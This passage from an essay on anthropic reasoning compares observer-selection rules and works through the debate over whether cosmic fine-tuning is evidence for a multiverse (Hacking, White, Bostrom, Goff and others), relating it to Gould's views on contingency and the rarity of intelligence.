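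| Suitable planets | Chance of any observers if intelligence arises on one in a billion | Support for "half of planets" if you reason as a random actual observer | Support if you also favour more observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 500 million to 1 | 500 million to 1 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 | 500 million to 1 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 1.6 to 1 | 500 million to 1 |
| 1 trillion | Practically certain | None | 500 million to 1 |

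The second rule gives the same answer as if we had picked the Earth at random. Anyone who accepts it can argue from our existence alone that intelligence evolves fairly easily, and that Gould was wrong. Someone who accepts only the first rule can argue this way only if the universe is small.

Bostrom has a well-known story in which the second rule leads to a conclusion most people find absurd. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true.

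Carter and Leslie pointed out that the first rule also has an awkward consequence. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random human being would have a one-in-two chance of being among the first 100 billion with the smaller total, but only a one-in-2,000 chance with the larger. Being born this early would favour the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, even though we have learned nothing about any actual danger to humanity. The second rule cancels this effect exactly, because it favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1 for containing 1,000 times as many people.

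Carl Shulman and Bostrom applied the same reasoning in 2012 to how hard it is to build a machine with human-level intelligence. They pointed out that we would observe evolution's success on Earth even if it had failed on nearly every other planet, so that success does not by itself show that the task is easy. They added that the strength of the evidence depends on which rule we accept for reasoning from our own existence.

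### How rare intelligence could be

In *The Log Log Prior*, Brian Lacki estimates that the observable universe contains about 10²¹ rocky planets. To say whether any others have intelligent beings, we also need a prior for the chance that intelligence evolves on each one, and our own existence may do little to narrow down that chance.

The physicist Max Tegmark treated every power of ten as equally likely for the chance that intelligent life arises on a given planet. If that chance could be anything from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, only 21% of the prior probability is on values above 10⁻²¹, where we should expect intelligent life elsewhere. Lacki objected that nothing fixes the lower limit. Physics allows a finite number of arrangements of the observable universe, which suggests a limit of about one in 10 to the power 10¹²². But anyone who spread their belief evenly over all those powers of ten would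 be so sure we are alone that no observation of aliens could change their mind.

Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence needs. If each condition has a one-in-two chance of holding, ten conditions give a probability of about one in a thousand, and a hundred give about one in 10³⁰. Since we do not know the number of conditions even to the nearest power of ten, Lacki spread the prior over a wide range, but gave less weight to the most extreme values than Tegmark's method would. This gave an 18% probability that other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe. Different assumptions gave probabilities from 1.4% to 47%.

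The rule for reasoning as an observer can matter even more than the prior. Take Tegmark's range down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and suppose the universe has a fixed number of planets. If we weight each value by the number of observers it predicts, about 90% of the probability falls on values above one in ten. If we reason as random actual observers instead, and the universe is so large that even the lowest value would produce somebody, our existence does not change the prior at all. (In an infinite universe the weighting is hard even to define, because every value above zero predicts infinitely many observers.)

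Bostrom discusses a much more extreme estimate from Michael Hart, who at his most optimistic put the chance that the right molecules would collide to form a short, self-copying string of DNA at one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. An unknown chemical shortcut could make the origin of life far more likely. But even at Hart's odds, life would almost certainly begin somewhere if there were infinitely many Earthlike planets, and at Ayala's odds, so would intelligence. This answers Wallace much better than Gould's remark that something has to happen, because it explains why intelligent life in particular would exist.

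### Other planets as replays

Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, point out that other planets could provide the replays that Gould imagined. As they describe the contingency view, a trait such as intelligence should appear in a large enough collection of histories in proportion to its share of the possible forms of life. Only planets could provide such a collection, particularly those in the galactic habitable zone, which they model as a ring about 20,000 to 33,000 light years from the centre of the Milky Way.

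Gould imagined rerunning the history of life from the same ancestors, whereas each planet would have its own chemistry, climate and origin of life. The histories of other planets would be evidence about his general claim that complex outcomes are improbable, but weaker evidence about what would have happened on Earth if different animals had survived the Cambrian.

A survey of other planets could avoid the selection effect if astronomers chose the planets without knowing whether they were inhabited, and excluded the Earth. If astronomers could reliably detect intelligence and found none on 300 suitable planets, the chance of intelligence per planet would probably be below 1%, since at 1% they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. But even a survey of every star in the Milky Way could not distinguish a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

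### Hacking's gambler

Astronomers have observed other planets but no other universes. Some people infer that other universes exist because a single universe would have been very unlikely to permit life. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that this inference can involve what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy.

A gambler who enters a room just as somebody rolls a double six would be wrong to conclude from it that there have probably been many rolls already that night. The chance of a double six on that roll was one in 36, however many rolls came before it.

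Three philosophers, including Leslie, independently replied in 1988 that Hacking's example has no selection effect. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* adds one by making the gambler wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. The gambler has a one-in-36 chance of being called in if there is only one roll all night, and about a 94% chance if there are a hundred. A gambler who is called in can therefore reasonably favour a hundred rolls over one by about 34 to 1.

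Hacking objected to explanations that relied on the physicist John Wheeler's idea of an endless series of universes, each of which begins in a big bang, collapses, and gives way to another with randomly reset constants. He accepted explanations that assumed every possible universe exists, a view he attributed to Carter, because they left nothing to chance. Bostrom found this distinction hard to defend because, if each universe in Wheeler's series had the same chance of being like ours, an endless series would also produce a universe like ours with probability 1.

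### White's objection

The philosopher Roger White gave a more general version of Hacking's objection in 2000. White treated each universe as the roll of a die with n sides, only one of which permits life. Call our universe α, and suppose there are m universes. Then

P(some universe permits life) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ

P(α permits life) = 1/n

The probability that some universe permits life rises with the number of universes, m, but the probability that our universe, α, permits life does not. We know that α permits life, which is more specific than knowing that some universe does, and White argued that we have to use the more specific evidence. The fine-tuning of α is therefore no evidence that other universes exist.

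White illustrated the rule about specific evidence with an everyday case. If you feel sick, that is not evidence that Adam got drunk last night, because his drinking would not have made you ill. It would make it more likely that somebody in the room feels sick, but you know more specifically that the sick person is you.

*Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (2008) also concludes that our evidence should be "this universe is fine-tuned", even if there are many universes. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) says that other universes help only if any universe with the same properties as ours would count as ours.

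White replied that the gambler waiting outside will be called in no matter who rolls the double six, but we might not have existed if a different universe had been the lucky one. White thought a better comparison was a room of sleepers, each with a partner who rolls two dice once and wakes that sleeper only for a double six. When Jane wakes, she knows that her partner rolled a double six. She cannot infer that there are other sleepers, because their partners' rolls had no effect on her partner's roll.

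### Bostrom's symmetry reply

Bostrom replied that White has to treat α, our universe, differently from every other universe for no good reason. White accepts that if we knew only that some universe permits life, this would be evidence for many universes. If learning that this universe is α removes that support, as White holds, then learning that it is another universe, β, would have to increase it. We live in α and not in β because α permits life, so our being in α is not a second coincidence.

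Suppose there are either one or two universes, with equal probability, and each has a tiny chance 1/n of permitting life. If α is certain to exist either way, it permits life with probability 1/n in both cases, and White is right that we learn nothing about the number of universes from finding life in α. Finding life in β would prove that there are two, because β exists only in that case.

If a lone universe was equally likely to be α or β, the probability that α exists and permits life is 1/(2n) with one universe and 1/n with two. The evidence then favours two universes by 2 to 1, whether ours is α or β. White's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that our universe would have existed even if there had been only one, an assumption that is hard to justify.

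White had also compared universes to independent rolls of a die. Bostrom pointed out that in some theories universes form from a shared background, so facts about one can be evidence about the others. This can be true even if the universes are not physically connected. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, each with a big universe and a small one: a with d, b with e, or c with e. If you learn that you are in e, you know the big universe is b or c, which was only two-thirds likely before. So we cannot simply assume independence, but the example does not show that our universe's fine-tuning is evidence for other universes.

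On its own, the symmetry reply also proves too much. If α's existence is evidence for many universes because α is more likely to exist if there are many, then the existence of a universe containing nothing but chaotic light would be equally good evidence. Bostrom therefore needed an account in which it matters that α contains observers.

### The angel and the messenger

In Bostrom's parable, you are an angel, and God has gone away to create either one universe or many. You think the two are equally likely. A messenger returns and tells you that α exists. Your conclusion should depend on how the messenger came to report it.

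Suppose there are 1,000 possible universes, and ten of them, including α, would contain observers. God has created either one or 100 of the 1,000.

In Case 1, the messenger visits one of the universes God has created, chosen at random, and reports on it. If there is one universe, the chance that the report is about α is one in 1,000. If there are 100, α has a one-in-ten chance of being among them and, if it is, a one-in-100 chance of being the one visited. The combined chance is again one in 1,000, so a report about α is no evidence of how many universes there are.

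In Case 2, the messenger sets out to learn whether God created α, and finds that it exists. The chance of this is one in 1,000 if there is one universe and one in ten if there are 100, so the discovery favours 100 universes over one by 100 to 1. But Bostrom denied that we are in this position, because we did not choose α from a list of possible universes and then discover that it exists.

In Case 3, the messenger looks for a universe with observers and reports on one if there is one to find. Bostrom thought this was closer to our situation, since nobody observes a universe that has no observers. He then divided the case in two:

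- In Case 3a, God was determined to create at least one universe with observers. The messenger was certain to find one, and α had a one-in-ten chance of being the one reported, however many universes God created. The report is no evidence for many.
- In Case 3b, God did not aim at observers. One universe chosen at random has a 1% chance of containing them, while a collection of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one such universe. The report therefore favours many universes by about 65 to 1. It makes no further difference that the universe is α, which is as likely as any of the other nine to be the one reported.

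In Case 3b, the messenger's report is evidence for more universes only up to the number at which observers become nearly certain. If God had created either 500 or all 1,000 of the possible universes, the messenger would almost certainly have found observers in both cases, so the report would be little evidence for 1,000 over 500. The same was true of a trillion planets under the rule that treats you as a random actual observer.

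White can reject this comparison. The angel hears the news whichever universe has observers, just as the gambler outside the room is called in whoever rolls the double six. But we would not have heard anything if some other universe had had observers instead of ours. The parable is persuasive only to someone who accepts Bostrom's method of treating us as interchangeable with the observers who would have existed in our place.

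### The dispute since White

Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, defends White with a new story, because White's Jane existed before the dice were rolled, whereas we did not exist before our universe. In Goff's version, Jane learns that the doctor who performed the IVF that led to her birth was having a nervous breakdown and had decided to fertilise the egg only if two dice came up double six. She concludes that many other doctors must have done the same, which Goff thinks is plainly a mistake.

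This is less obvious than Goff suggests. If a thousand doctors had used dice, a random person would be a thousand times as likely to owe their conception to dice as if only one had, so Jane's discovery is some evidence that the practice is more common than she thought. Goff is right that the improbability of a double six adds nothing, since the same would be true if the doctors had tossed coins. But many people exist in this story whether or not Jane's doctor rolls a double six. If a lone universe fails to permit life, nobody exists, which is why the improbability matters in Bostrom's reasoning.

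Goff spends more time on another reply to White, which is that our universe, α, could not have existed with other constants. If its constants are part of what makes it the universe it is, more universes make it more likely that α exists. Goff answers that the same reasoning would apply to a lifeless universe with its own constants, so the argument does not depend on life. He also argues that a universe's constants are not essential to it in the multiverse physicists discuss most. In that multiverse, inflation, a rapid expansion of space, keeps producing universes, and each gets its constants by chance from those that string theory allows, so ours could have turned out lifeless.

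Both sides of the dispute had found analogies that suited them, so Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, turned to general rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world. They found that under the leading rules, at least in an idealised setting, fine-tuned life in our universe is evidence for a multiverse. They also proved two theorems showing that the same is true under any rule that meets a few reasonable conditions. This is the strongest case against White because it does not depend on choosing between dice analogies.

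People using the two rules for observers can agree on which hypothesis the evidence supports but disagree on how strongly. Suppose each universe has a one-in-a-million chance of permitting life, and compare one universe with a trillion. Someone who reasons as if randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist should favour a trillion universes by a million to 1, because that many universes make observers practically certain. Someone who also gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers should favour a trillion universes by a trillion to 1.

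But this second person would have favoured a trillion universes just as strongly if every universe permitted life. Under that rule, our existence supports a multiverse, but fine-tuning adds no further support. White similarly objected that the method of another critic, Darren Bradley, would support many universes even if ours were not fine-tuned. Reasoning as a random actual observer avoids this objection, because if every universe permitted life, one universe would be enough to guarantee that observers exist.

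In *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* (2024), Bradford Saad answers White by distinguishing the support that evidence gives an ideal reasoner from the support it gives a non-ideal one. In *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse* (2025), Saad compares the universe with the Earth, whose features also seem to lie in a very narrow range that suits life. People usually look for a more modest explanation for the Earth's features than for the universe's.

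The comparison is a problem for White's argument. Other planets do not make the Earth more likely to be habitable, yet because there are so many, nobody thinks we need a designer to explain why we live on a habitable one. White could reply that astronomers discovered the other planets with telescopes and did not infer them from the Earth's habitability. This is a fair point about evidence, but White would then be conceding that the existence of many planets, once we know about them, removes most of the puzzle.

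The philosopher Simon Friederich suggests that accepted standards of rationality may not let us decide whether the inference to a multiverse is fallacious. Independent evidence for a particular multiverse theory would make the dispute less important, but he is sceptical that we will find any.

### What a multiverse would do for Gould

In a multiverse, intelligent beings will find themselves only in universes that permit life, and those universes can exist without anyone having wanted them to. This would protect Gould's conclusion from the shortest-straw example, which defeats his own argument, because the existence of life somewhere in a large enough multiverse would not be improbable.

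Bostrom thought it ironic that Gould had attacked anthropic reasoning, since such reasoning offers an alternative to design as an explanation of fine-tuning. A multiverse would also answer Gould's question about diprotons without guessing what a creator would prefer, since universes full of diprotons might exist too, with no observers in them.

White could still ask why our universe in particular permits life. If we had independent evidence for many universes, this would be like asking why Gould was born rather than a sister, when somebody was likely to be born.

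Without independent evidence, Gould's argument depends a good deal on whether White or Bostrom is right. Suppose that a universe has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of permitting life, and that before considering this you give a large multiverse a probability of one in ten and a designer who wants life one in 1,000. If Bostrom is right, and either the multiverse or the designer would make observers nearly certain, the multiverse ends up about 100 times as probable as the designer. If White is right, the multiverse gives our universe no better chance of permitting life than a single universe would, and the designer ends up with nearly all the probability. Gould would then have to rely on his doubt that we can say what a mind would choose.
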